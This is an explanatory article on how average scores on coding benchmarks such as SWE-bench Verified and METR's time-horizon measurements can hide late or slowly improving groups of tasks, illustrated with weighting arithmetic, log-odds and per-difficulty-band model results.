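# Slow progress hidden by high average scores on coding benchmarks

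## What does a coding benchmark score average over?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems, called tasks, with a way of grading the answers. Researchers use it to compare how well AI models write software. The main result is usually the success rate, or aggregate score, which is the share of tasks a model solves. AI companies quote this number when they release a model, and many readers take it as a measure of how good AI has become at programming.

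The success rate is an average over tasks that can differ in how long they would take a programmer, from five minutes to most of a day, and in whether they require fixing a bug or adding a feature. Tasks that share such a property form a subclass of the benchmark. If a subclass is small, the average can rise toward 100% while the model still fails most of the tasks in it, or improves on them more slowly than on the rest.

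### From a bug report to a pass or a fail

The best-known family of such benchmarks began with *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which took its tasks from the public history of twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users there report bugs or request features in "issues", and programmers respond with "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

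One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The issue describes a Sphinx extension that formats the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on. A model receives the issue text and the code from before the human fix, but not the tests. It must return a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for this kind of work, edited the right function. But its patch made the function behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the human fix checks the setting first. One hidden test generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. The two differed, so the test failed and the task counted as unsolved.

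A patch gets credit only if it passes all the tests that failed before the human fix (fail-to-pass tests) and all the tests that already passed (pass-to-pass tests), which check that nothing else has broken. SWE-Llama's nearly correct patch therefore scored zero, the same as no patch.

Models also give different answers on different runs, so a score depends on how many attempts the rules allow. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimate that most coding benchmarks still use. If a model writes n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

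pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score is the mean of this quantity over all problems. With k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n, the plain share of correct answers, and this is pass@1. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of 164 short problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. They also printed three of the problems, on which a single answer from Codex had a 0.9, a 0.17 and a 0.005 chance of passing. The mean of the three is 0.36. Even on one small benchmark of similar-looking exercises, then, pass@1 mixes tasks that a model almost always solves with tasks that it almost never solves.

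On SWE-bench, the model runs inside a harness, or scaffold, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes as the software that processes inputs, carries out the model's tool calls and returns results. The harness behind the *SWE-bench Verified* results from Epoch AI, a research institute, provides a command line and two file-editing tools, and shows the model after every step how much text it may still read and write. Epoch AI also cuts off the network and deletes the project's later history, where a model could otherwise look up the human fix. When Epoch AI overhauled this set-up in February 2026 and reran key models, their scores rose significantly.

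On the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by the testing company Vals AI, GPT 5.5 scores 82.6% in a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% in Codex (here OpenAI's coding tool) and 76.2% in Factory. A rise in scores from one year to the next can therefore come from the model, the harness or both. These effects are harder to separate on SWE-bench's main leaderboard, because it lists simple agent loops next to systems that make several attempts and choose among them. Its maintainers run a separate comparison of the models themselves, with only a command line.

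Scores on this family of tasks have risen quickly. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench. By September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of 500 tasks. The next model scored 96.4%, a difference of three tasks. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. Vals AI has stopped running new models on it for this reason.

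### The score as a weighted sum

Suppose that a benchmark has N tasks, that N_k of them belong to subclass k, and that a model solves a share p_k of that subclass. The model then solves p_k × N_k tasks in each subclass. Adding these up and dividing by N gives the aggregate score S:

S = Σ w_k p_k, with w_k = N_k / N.

The weight w_k is the subclass's share of the tasks, and the weights add up to 1. If a newer model takes the same benchmark, the weights stay put and only the success rates move, so subtracting the old score from the new one gives

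ΔS = Σ w_k Δp_k.

A gain in a subclass counts in proportion to how many tasks the subclass has, however difficult or valuable those tasks are.

The weights can be very uneven, as in SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks fall into four difficulty bands, based on estimates of how long a human engineer would need. Vals AI gives the following task counts for each band.

| Estimated human time | Tasks | Weight | Effect on the score of a 10-point gain in this band |
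|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 38.8% | 3.88 points |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 52.2% | 5.22 points |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8.4% | 0.84 points |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0.6% | 0.06 points |

A model that solved all 455 tasks under an hour and none of the 45 longer ones would score 91%. If its successor also solved 10% of the longer tasks, that would be a real change for anyone interested in longer work. But the total score would rise by only 0.9 points, a seventh of the difference that the choice of harness made to GPT 5.5's score.

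The same arithmetic limits how much an average can hide. A model can fail every task in a subclass of weight w and still score 1 − w. If its average score S is higher than that, it must have solved at least a fraction 1 − (1 − S)/w of the subclass. A model that scores 97% on SWE-bench Verified has failed only 15 tasks, so it has solved at least 30 of the 45 that take over an hour, or two thirds. But a model could fail all three tasks that take over four hours and still score 99.4%. As scores rise, the subclasses that could remain entirely unsolved get smaller.

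### Where the time estimates come from

The bands date from 2024, when OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three developers separately labelled each task for the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the tests. OpenAI dropped any task in which at least one of them saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the remainder, it took as many tasks estimated to take over an hour as possible, then chose others at random to reach 500. The public data includes the time estimates, which SWE-bench's dataset guide lists as a "difficulty" field for the Verified version, so anyone with a model's task-by-task results can split the score by band.

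Annotators estimated these times rather than measuring them. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told them to estimate how long an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase would need to understand the problem, find a solution and write the code. The annotators had first studied the human solution and its tests, which can make a fix look quicker than it is. They were not necessarily experts in the project.

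*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) checked a few of the time estimates by timing engineers on the tasks. Four tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so two of them belong in the band from one to four hours. Two tasks estimated to take one to four hours took between two and three hours each. Six tasks is a very small sample, and part of the discrepancy may be because the engineers did not know the code.

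Agreement among the annotators was also low. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's raw labels to compute Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.24 for the clarity of issues and 0.41 for the adequacy of tests, below the usual minimum of about 0.67. The calculation left out the time estimates, but the same annotators made those too.

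The bands are still somewhat informative. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) found that the human fix changes 5 lines on average in the shortest band, 14 in the next and 50 in the band from one to four hours. The bands therefore seem reliable as a rough ordering of groups of tasks, but not as labels for individual tasks.

### Different weights, different score

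The weights depend on which projects the benchmark's builders picked and which tasks they threw out. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a version with JavaScript projects and issues that mostly contain images, sorts its tasks into the same four time bands and compares the result with the two Python versions. The last column below gives the score these weights would produce for the imaginary model from before, which solves every task that takes under an hour and none that take longer.

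| Benchmark | Under 15 min | 15 min to 1 h | 1 to 4 h | Over 4 h | Score of the imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.8% | 52.2% | 8.4% | 0.6% | 91% |
| SWE-bench (original) | 24.5% | 53.3% | 19.4% | 2.8% | 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 13% | 43% | 38% | 6% | 56% |

The model's ability in each band is the same in all three rows. OpenAI's screening accounts for much of the difference between the two Python versions. Of the 1,699 tasks OpenAI examined, about 377 were estimated to take over an hour. Only 45 of those, or 12%, ended up in Verified, while roughly a third of all the tasks survived the screening. Longer tasks more often had a flaw, or at least something that one annotator in three objected to.

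Weights also have a large effect on real results. *SWE-bench Multimodal* tested GPT-4o in a harness called SWE-agent M, which solved 51.9% of the tasks from the mapping library OpenLayers but only 1.5% of those from the design system Carbon. On tasks from before October 2023, when the model's training data ended, it scored 11.0%. The researchers then recalculated that score from the same runs using the project mix of the later tasks, in which OpenLayers was much more common, and got 27.6%.

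A change of benchmark can thus raise a score just by changing the share of tasks in each band. Comparing success rates within each band shows whether that explains the whole increase. OpenAI made this comparison in 2024 for the original SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified, which has a larger share of short tasks. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original and 33.2% on Verified. Averaged over several harnesses, success rates also rose within the bands, so the new mix of tasks was not the whole explanation. The rise was clearest in the two shortest bands, which had the most tasks. This fits the intended effect of removing tasks that no correct solution could pass.

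The mix of tasks also differs from the mix of professional software work. Brand and Denain report that SWE-bench Verified is 87% bug fixes, 9% feature requests and 4% refactorings, which restructure code without changing its behaviour. Nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain attribute the dominance of small fixes to the selection rules. A pull request that comes with its own tests and answers a clearly written issue is likely to be a small, isolated repair. Engineers also design systems and work from vague requests, but such work has little or no weight in the score. A company with a different mix of work would need different weights, but reweighting can't account for work that the benchmark leaves out entirely, because there is no success rate for it.

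### A low level and a low rate of improvement

The average can hide that a model's success rate on a subclass of tasks is currently low, or that it is rising slowly. People easily confuse the two because in both cases AI seems bad at that group of tasks.

Under the same SWE-bench Verified weights, a hypothetical model that solves 60% of the tasks under an hour and 10% of the longer ones scores 55.5%. A year later, its successor solves 80% of the shorter tasks. If success on the longer tasks has stayed at 10%, the new score is 73.7%. If it has also risen by 20 points, to 30%, the new score is 75.5%. The two totals differ by only nine tasks out of 500, and either would look like a year of strong progress. Splitting only the newer score by task length would not show which had happened, because success on the longer tasks is far lower in both cases. Distinguishing stagnation from steady improvement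 at a lower level requires the success rate on the longer tasks from at least two dates.

Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents did worse on messier software and research tasks but did not improve visibly more slowly on them. They scored each task for "messiness" by counting properties such as an unfamiliar situation, a resource that can run out or a need for real-time coordination. With each additional property, the agents' success rate fell about 8 percentage points further below what the task's length would predict. Among tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy half.

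Percentage points are a crude unit for such comparisons. A subclass at 95% can gain only five more points, and in a subclass at 0%, a model may get closer to correct solutions for a long time before its score rises, because grading is all-or-nothing.

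## Is a lagging group of tasks improving slowly, or only starting later?

Log-odds are a better unit for this comparison. They are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, rates of 73%, 88% and 95% to 1, 2 and 3, and rates of 27%, 12% and 5% to −1, −2 and −3. Log-odds rise without limit as the success rate approaches 100%. Going from 95% to 98% counts for as much as going from 50% to 73%, because both steps multiply the ratio of successes to failures by about 2.7.

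The same scale appears in item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Researchers use it to estimate an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question from the record of who answered what. Its simplest form is the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model. For a coding benchmark, it gives the chance that an AI model solves a task as

P = σ(ability − difficulty), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

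The log-odds of success are then ability minus difficulty. An AI model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. If its successor has one more unit of ability, the log-odds rise by one on every task, easy or hard. So if a single kind of ability determines the results, the log-odds should rise at the same rate in every subclass, however different their success rates are.

### A worked example

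Suppose the best AI models start with an ability of 0 and gain one unit every six months, and a benchmark has three subclasses with difficulties of −1, 1 and 4.

| Difficulty of the subclass | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |

The hardest subclass seems to stagnate in the first year, when its success rate rises by 10 points while that of the middle subclass rises by 46. In the second year, the hardest subclass gains 38 points, more than either of the others, although ability rises at the same pace throughout.

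If the log-odds on the hardest subclass instead rise by only half a unit every six months, its success rates are 2%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 12%. The two versions of this subclass differ by two percentage points after six months and by seven after a year. In a subclass the size of SWE-bench Verified's 45 longer tasks, that one-year difference would be about five tasks solved in the faster version and two in the slower. The difference becomes clear only in the second year, and by the end of it the counts are 22 or 23 tasks in the faster version and five in the slower.

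The first version is a late subclass. It starts lower, but its log-odds rise as fast as those of the other tasks. The second is a slow subclass, whose log-odds rise at a lower rate. If we write the log-odds as s × ability − difficulty, a late subclass has a higher difficulty, while a slow subclass has s below 1, so each unit of ability raises its log-odds by less. A subclass can be both far behind and slow, as the second version is here.

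### Points, log-odds and months

Progress on a subclass can be measured in percentage points, in log-odds, or as a delay, which is the number of months between the easiest subclass reaching a given success rate and this subclass reaching it. The table shows all three measures for the example, extending the easiest subclass's curve backwards in time where necessary.

| Subclass | Points gained, year 1 | Points gained, year 2 | Log-odds gained in two years | Delay at the start | Delay after two years |
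|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 22 | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Middle | 46 | 22 | 4 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Hardest, late | 10 | 38 | 4 | 30 months | 30 months |
| Hardest, slow | 3 | 7 | 2 | 30 months | 42 months |

Ranking subclasses by their progress in percentage points gives a different order each year. The gain in points mostly reflects how close a subclass is to 50%, where the same gain in ability changes the success rate most. Log-odds and delay both distinguish a subclass that started late from one that is improving slowly, but each measure has a weakness.

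Log-odds can mislead when a subclass mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose half the tasks in the hardest subclass have a difficulty of 2 and the other half 6. The average is still 4, and every task improves at the full rate. But the subclass's success rate rises from 6% to 50% in two years, a gain of 2.7 in log-odds, when it would have gained 4 if all its tasks had a difficulty of 4. A late subclass with a wide spread of difficulties can therefore look slow. Estimating a difficulty for each task avoids this error, but requires task-by-task results. Log-odds are also undefined at 0% and 100%, so a subclass in which no model has solved anything has no measurable rate.

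Measuring delay requires no assumption about the right scale, because it only compares the dates on which two subclasses reach the same success rate. But delay depends on the general pace of progress. If ability began to rise twice as fast, the delay from a 5-unit gap would shrink from 30 months to 15, and a late subclass would seem to be catching up even though its difficulty had not changed. This matters for recent data because progress on software tasks has sped up.

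### Difficulty measured in human time

In the example, difficulty is an abstract number. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, ties it to how long a task takes a person. The statistical model in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is

P = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task and h and β are numbers estimated for each AI model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The number h is the AI model's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. It isn't the time the AI spends. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

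This is the one-parameter model with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, plus a slope, β, for how strongly success depends on task length. On METR's own tasks, the slope averages about 0.6 per doubling of length, so each doubling multiplies the number of failures per success by about 1.8. The slope also determines how much the horizon shrinks when a higher success rate is required. At a slope of 0.6, the task length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time is a fifth of its 50% horizon. The measured ratio in the 2025 paper was between a quarter and a sixth.

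METR fitted this curve to each AI model's results and plotted the horizons against release dates. The horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in early 2025, doubling about every 207 days. If horizons double at a steady rate and the curve's slope stays the same, the log-odds of success rise at the same rate on tasks of every length, so long tasks start later but don't improve more slowly. With a doubling time of seven months, tasks 16 times as long (four doublings) reach any given success rate 28 months later.

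If the slope rose from one AI model to the next, the gap in success rates between short and long tasks would widen, and the 80% horizon would grow faster than the 50% horizon. The 2025 data showed little sign of this, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. In a March 2026 research note, METR tested the assumption of a single slope by leaving groups of related tasks out of the fit and predicting the results on them. A single slope for all AI models predicted these results better than a separate slope for each. METR's explanation is that separate slopes add noise that outweighs their benefit, so small differences between AI models could still exist.

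A constant slope also assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. They estimated the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks from which of 26 AI models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so for AI models, a typical 30-minute task in this collection is barely harder than a typical 2-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

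Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the log-odds of success against release date for fixed task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. A slow subclass would show up most directly in this plot, as a line less steep than the others. But their statistical model gives all AI models the same slope, so the lines move together largely by assumption. They warn that nothing guarantees a straight line beyond the longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. If the curve steepened there, the horizon would grow more slowly even if ability kept rising at the same rate.

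Tasks that take people the same amount of time also vary widely in difficulty for models. METR reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest. Difficulty bands based on human time therefore mix easier and harder tasks, so a band can appear to improve slowly in log-odds when its tasks only started improving later.

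### How far the horizons can be trusted

The estimated horizons of the strongest AI models depend heavily on choices in the analysis, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. In METR's March 2026 note, leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Other reasonable curve shapes lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

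One test in the note changed the data so that Opus 4.6 solved every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few real failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

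The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. METR estimates that it often changes the measured horizon by a factor of two in either direction. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the same AI models. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. Because estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. The mix of tasks can therefore change the estimated rate of progress as well as the estimated level. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a timed human solution, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

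Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3. Part of the reason is that if every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

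When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It published new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

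At that speed, and if the slope is still about 0.6, the log-odds of success on tasks of a given length rise by one every six months, as in the worked example. The difficulty gap of 5 in that example would mean that tasks in the hardest subclass are about 320 times as long as those in the easiest, for example 27 hours instead of 5 minutes.

Few forecasters expected this pace. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. By early March this already felt much too conservative to her (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The horizon had risen from about five hours to about twelve between two models released two and a half months apart, although the 95% confidence interval for the new figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

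### Different kinds of work

Long tasks may be a slow subclass, and so may whole kinds of work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks and, by a different method, for Tesla's self-driving software. METR estimated both horizon and slope when a benchmark published results for separate groups of tasks. For benchmarks that published only a total, it assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that total.

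| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competitive programming, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla self-driving | not directly comparable | doubling about every 20 months |

Computer use looks like a group that started later. Its horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter, which puts it 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind, or 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling. METR read a lag of about two years off its chart. Inaccurate mouse clicks could explain part of the gap. The paper for OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to them. METR notes that they may not explain the low scores on the other benchmark, WebArena.

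Self-driving is slow by the definition used here. Its doubling time is 20 months, compared with 4 for the faster group, so each further doubling adds 16 months to its delay. METR nevertheless concluded that progress was not clearly sub-exponential in any domain it examined, meaning that no domain's doubling time was clearly getting longer. A domain with a constant doubling time is still improving exponentially, but it keeps falling further behind domains with shorter doubling times.

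The method also fails where human time doesn't predict difficulty. On video questions, longer videos were barely harder for AI models. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price wasn't significantly related to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, so METR advised against computing a horizon in dollars. Sorting tasks by a property that doesn't predict difficulty would give subclasses of nearly equal difficulty, which would hide any late or slow group.

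### What a slow group does to a forecast

Suppose the leading subclass gains r units of log-odds per month, and a lagging one starts g units behind and gains s × r per month. The leading subclass takes D / r months to rise by D units, and the lagging one takes (D + g) / (s × r) months to reach the same level. The delay between them is g / r months for any D if s is 1, but it grows with D if s is below 1.

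In the worked example, the easiest subclass starts at 73% and reaches 98% after 18 months. The late version of the hardest subclass reaches those levels in months 30 and 48, 30 months behind each time. The slow version reaches them in months 60 and 96, so its delay grows from 60 months to 78. Someone who mistook the slow version for the late one after the first year would predict 98% success four years too early.

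A lagging group also limits how much AI can speed up a whole project. Let f be the fraction of the original working time that goes to tasks AI doesn't accelerate, and suppose AI does everything else k times as fast. The project then takes f + (1 − f) / k of its former time, and the total speed-up is

1 / (f + (1 − f) / k).

If a fraction f of a project's work stays at human speed and the rest becomes k times as fast, the whole project becomes less than 1/f times as fast, however large k is. This is Amdahl's law. For example, if 10% of the work stays at human speed, the limit is 10 times as fast. Doing the rest ten times as fast makes the project 5.3 times as fast, and doing it a hundred times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast.

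The fraction is a share of time, so a benchmark score, which counts tasks, can't be used in its place. An imaginary model that solves only the SWE-bench Verified tasks under an hour would score 91%. The unsolved 9% are the longest tasks and make up about 40% of the total human time, assuming that each task takes the middle of its time band and that the three in the open-ended band take six hours each. The speed-up could then be at most 2.5, not the limit of about 11 that the 91% might suggest.

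The limit assumes that a project always needs the same amount of each kind of work. People can often rearrange a project to need less of the work that has become the bottleneck, for example by running many cheap trials instead of a few carefully planned ones. This raises the limit without any progress on the lagging tasks. A group of tasks that only started improving later stops being a bottleneck after a predictable wait, but one that improves slowly could hold a project back for much longer.

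*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on the total speed-up at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) METR estimated that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. It observed no bottlenecks. If the whole doubling came from faster work, at most half of the original work can have remained at its old speed. The doubling is consistent with 40% of the work never speeding up, which would eventually cap the total speed-up at 2.5 times, but also with only 4%, which would cap it at 25 times. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly takes the doubling to rule out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but thinks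 that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

AI models may well improve at different rates on different kinds of task. METR's main trend comes from self-contained tasks with clear success criteria that a program can check. Work that depends on vague goals or on knowledge of an organisation could have a longer doubling time, and a trend fitted to the first kind would not show this. In its comparison across domains, METR wrote that the date and speed of automation will likely depend on progress on the last skills to be automated. It had little evidence about those skills, because computer use was the only domain with short horizons that it studied. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train AI models on similar ones. METR also thought it plausible that researchers build benchmarks in areas where they expect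 progress soon. Its sample would then contain mostly domains that improve quickly, and the absence of stagnation in it would be weak evidence about other domains.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that everyday work inside AI companies is such a slow group. He compares the horizons at 80% success that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work with those METR's method would give the same models. The METR horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if everyday work had only started later, it would be about a year and a half behind at the current pace.

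Naam's evidence for slow improvement is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far less between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A slowly improving group would produce a widening gap, but so could an error in the benchmark horizons used for this comparison. Naam derived those horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rather than from METR's measurements. Four months is also a short time to measure a rate. In the worked example, the late and slow versions of the hardest subclass were still at 5% and 3% after six months.

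## What happened to the hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified?

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in the first half of 2025, solved 6 of the 42 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the one-to-four-hour difficulty band. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, solved 38. Both figures come from Vals AI, which published success rates by difficulty band for 88 entries. It ran 84 of them in mini-SWE-agent, so differences between those entries come mostly from the models. The table lists six of those entries in order of release.

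| Model | Release | All 500 tasks | Under 15 min | 15 min to 1 h | 1 to 4 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | first half of 2025 | 54.4% | 73% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 78.2% | 90% | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | April–July 2026 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% |
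| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

The date for GPT-5 is from *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a Princeton leaderboard that uses 50 of the tasks, and the date for Opus 4.6 is from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports an average of 96.0% on the benchmark over five trials, so Vals AI's score is not the result of a lucky run.

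A model can score 97% while solving only 30 of the 45 tasks that take over an hour. Opus 5 solved 41 of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scored 96.4% and solved all 45, so its 18 failures were all on shorter tasks. Among the seven models that scored 95% or more, the difference in success rate between shorter and longer tasks had almost disappeared. On average, they solved 97% of the tasks under 15 minutes and 95% of those in both the 15-minute to one-hour and the one-to-four-hour bands.

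All seven also solved the three tasks that take over four hours, but three are too few to show a trend. Mistral Large 3 solved one of them but only 5% of the tasks that take one to four hours, while Opus 4.5, a far stronger model, solved none of the three.

### Equal scores and unequal models

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both solved 398 tasks, or 79.6%. Sonnet 5 solved 76% of the one-to-four-hour tasks, while Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 50%. Gemini made up the difference on tasks under an hour, solving 376 to Sonnet's 364. Inkling Small has a higher total than either, 82.2%, but solved only 43% of the one-to-four-hour tasks. Ranking models by total score would mislead someone choosing one for longer work.

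The average also hid how fast some models were improving on longer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 70.0%. Sonnet 5, dated June 30, 2026 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), scored less than ten points higher. Its success rate rose only from 83% to 84% on the shortest tasks, but from 31% to 76% on tasks of one to four hours. Sonnet 5 solved 19 more of these longer tasks, which added only 3.8 points to the total because so few of the benchmark's tasks are that long.

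The choice of harness also affected some difficulty bands more than others. GPT-5.5 scored about six points higher in mini-SWE-agent than in Codex or Factory, but in all three it solved 20 or 21 of the 42 tasks estimated to take one to four hours. Nearly all of the difference came from tasks estimated to take less than an hour.

Among the 20 highest-scoring entries, success rates vary more on tasks of one to four hours (43% to 100%) than on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour (80% to 97%). Vals AI, however, comments that the clearest differences between models appear on the tasks of 15 minutes to an hour. Those tasks have the greatest effect on the total score because they make up more than half of the benchmark.

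### Late, not slow

The three bands' success rates rose by 25, 49 and 76 percentage points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 5. These gains partly depend on each band's starting rate, so the next table shows the gains in log-odds over three periods. Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Gain in log-odds | Under 15 min | 15 min to 1 h | 1 to 4 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Opus 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
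| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Whole period | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Models solved the one-to-four-hour tasks later than the others, but improved on them at least as fast. Opus 5 solved 38 of the 42. It would have solved about 32 if the log-odds of success on these tasks had risen at the same rate as on the shortest tasks, and about 17 at half that rate.

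Gains were also larger on longer tasks within each company's models. This matters because the sequence mixes models from three companies, and a company could have paid special attention to long tasks. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's gains were 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, from the shortest of the three bands to the longest. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's were 1.8, 2.3 and about 4.8. Anthropic's two Sonnet models show the same pattern even more strongly.

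The delay between the shortest tasks and the longer ones also shrank. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 73% of the shortest tasks, and roughly a year later Opus 4.8 solved 74% of the tasks between one and four hours. The shortest tasks reached 88% in November 2025 and the longer ones 90% by July 2026, a delay of eight months at most. If the longer tasks were a slow subclass, the delay would have grown. Faster progress overall may explain some of this, since it shortens every delay.

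METR's time-horizon model would have predicted a lag of about this size. If a typical task takes 7.5 minutes in the shortest band and two hours in the one-to-four-hour band, the typical task lengths are four doublings apart. At METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling, the log-odds of success should differ by 2.4. The measured difference was 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.4 for Opus 4.5. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that horizons on SWE-bench Verified were doubling in under three months, and four doublings at that pace take just under a year.

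By Opus 4.8, however, the difference had shrunk to 1.5, which a single ability acting equally on all tasks cannot explain. Companies may have trained their newer models more on long tasks. Faulty tests could also have limited scores in the shortest band, where a strong model has few other reasons to fail. Or the models may have memorized some of the solutions.

### How firm is this result?

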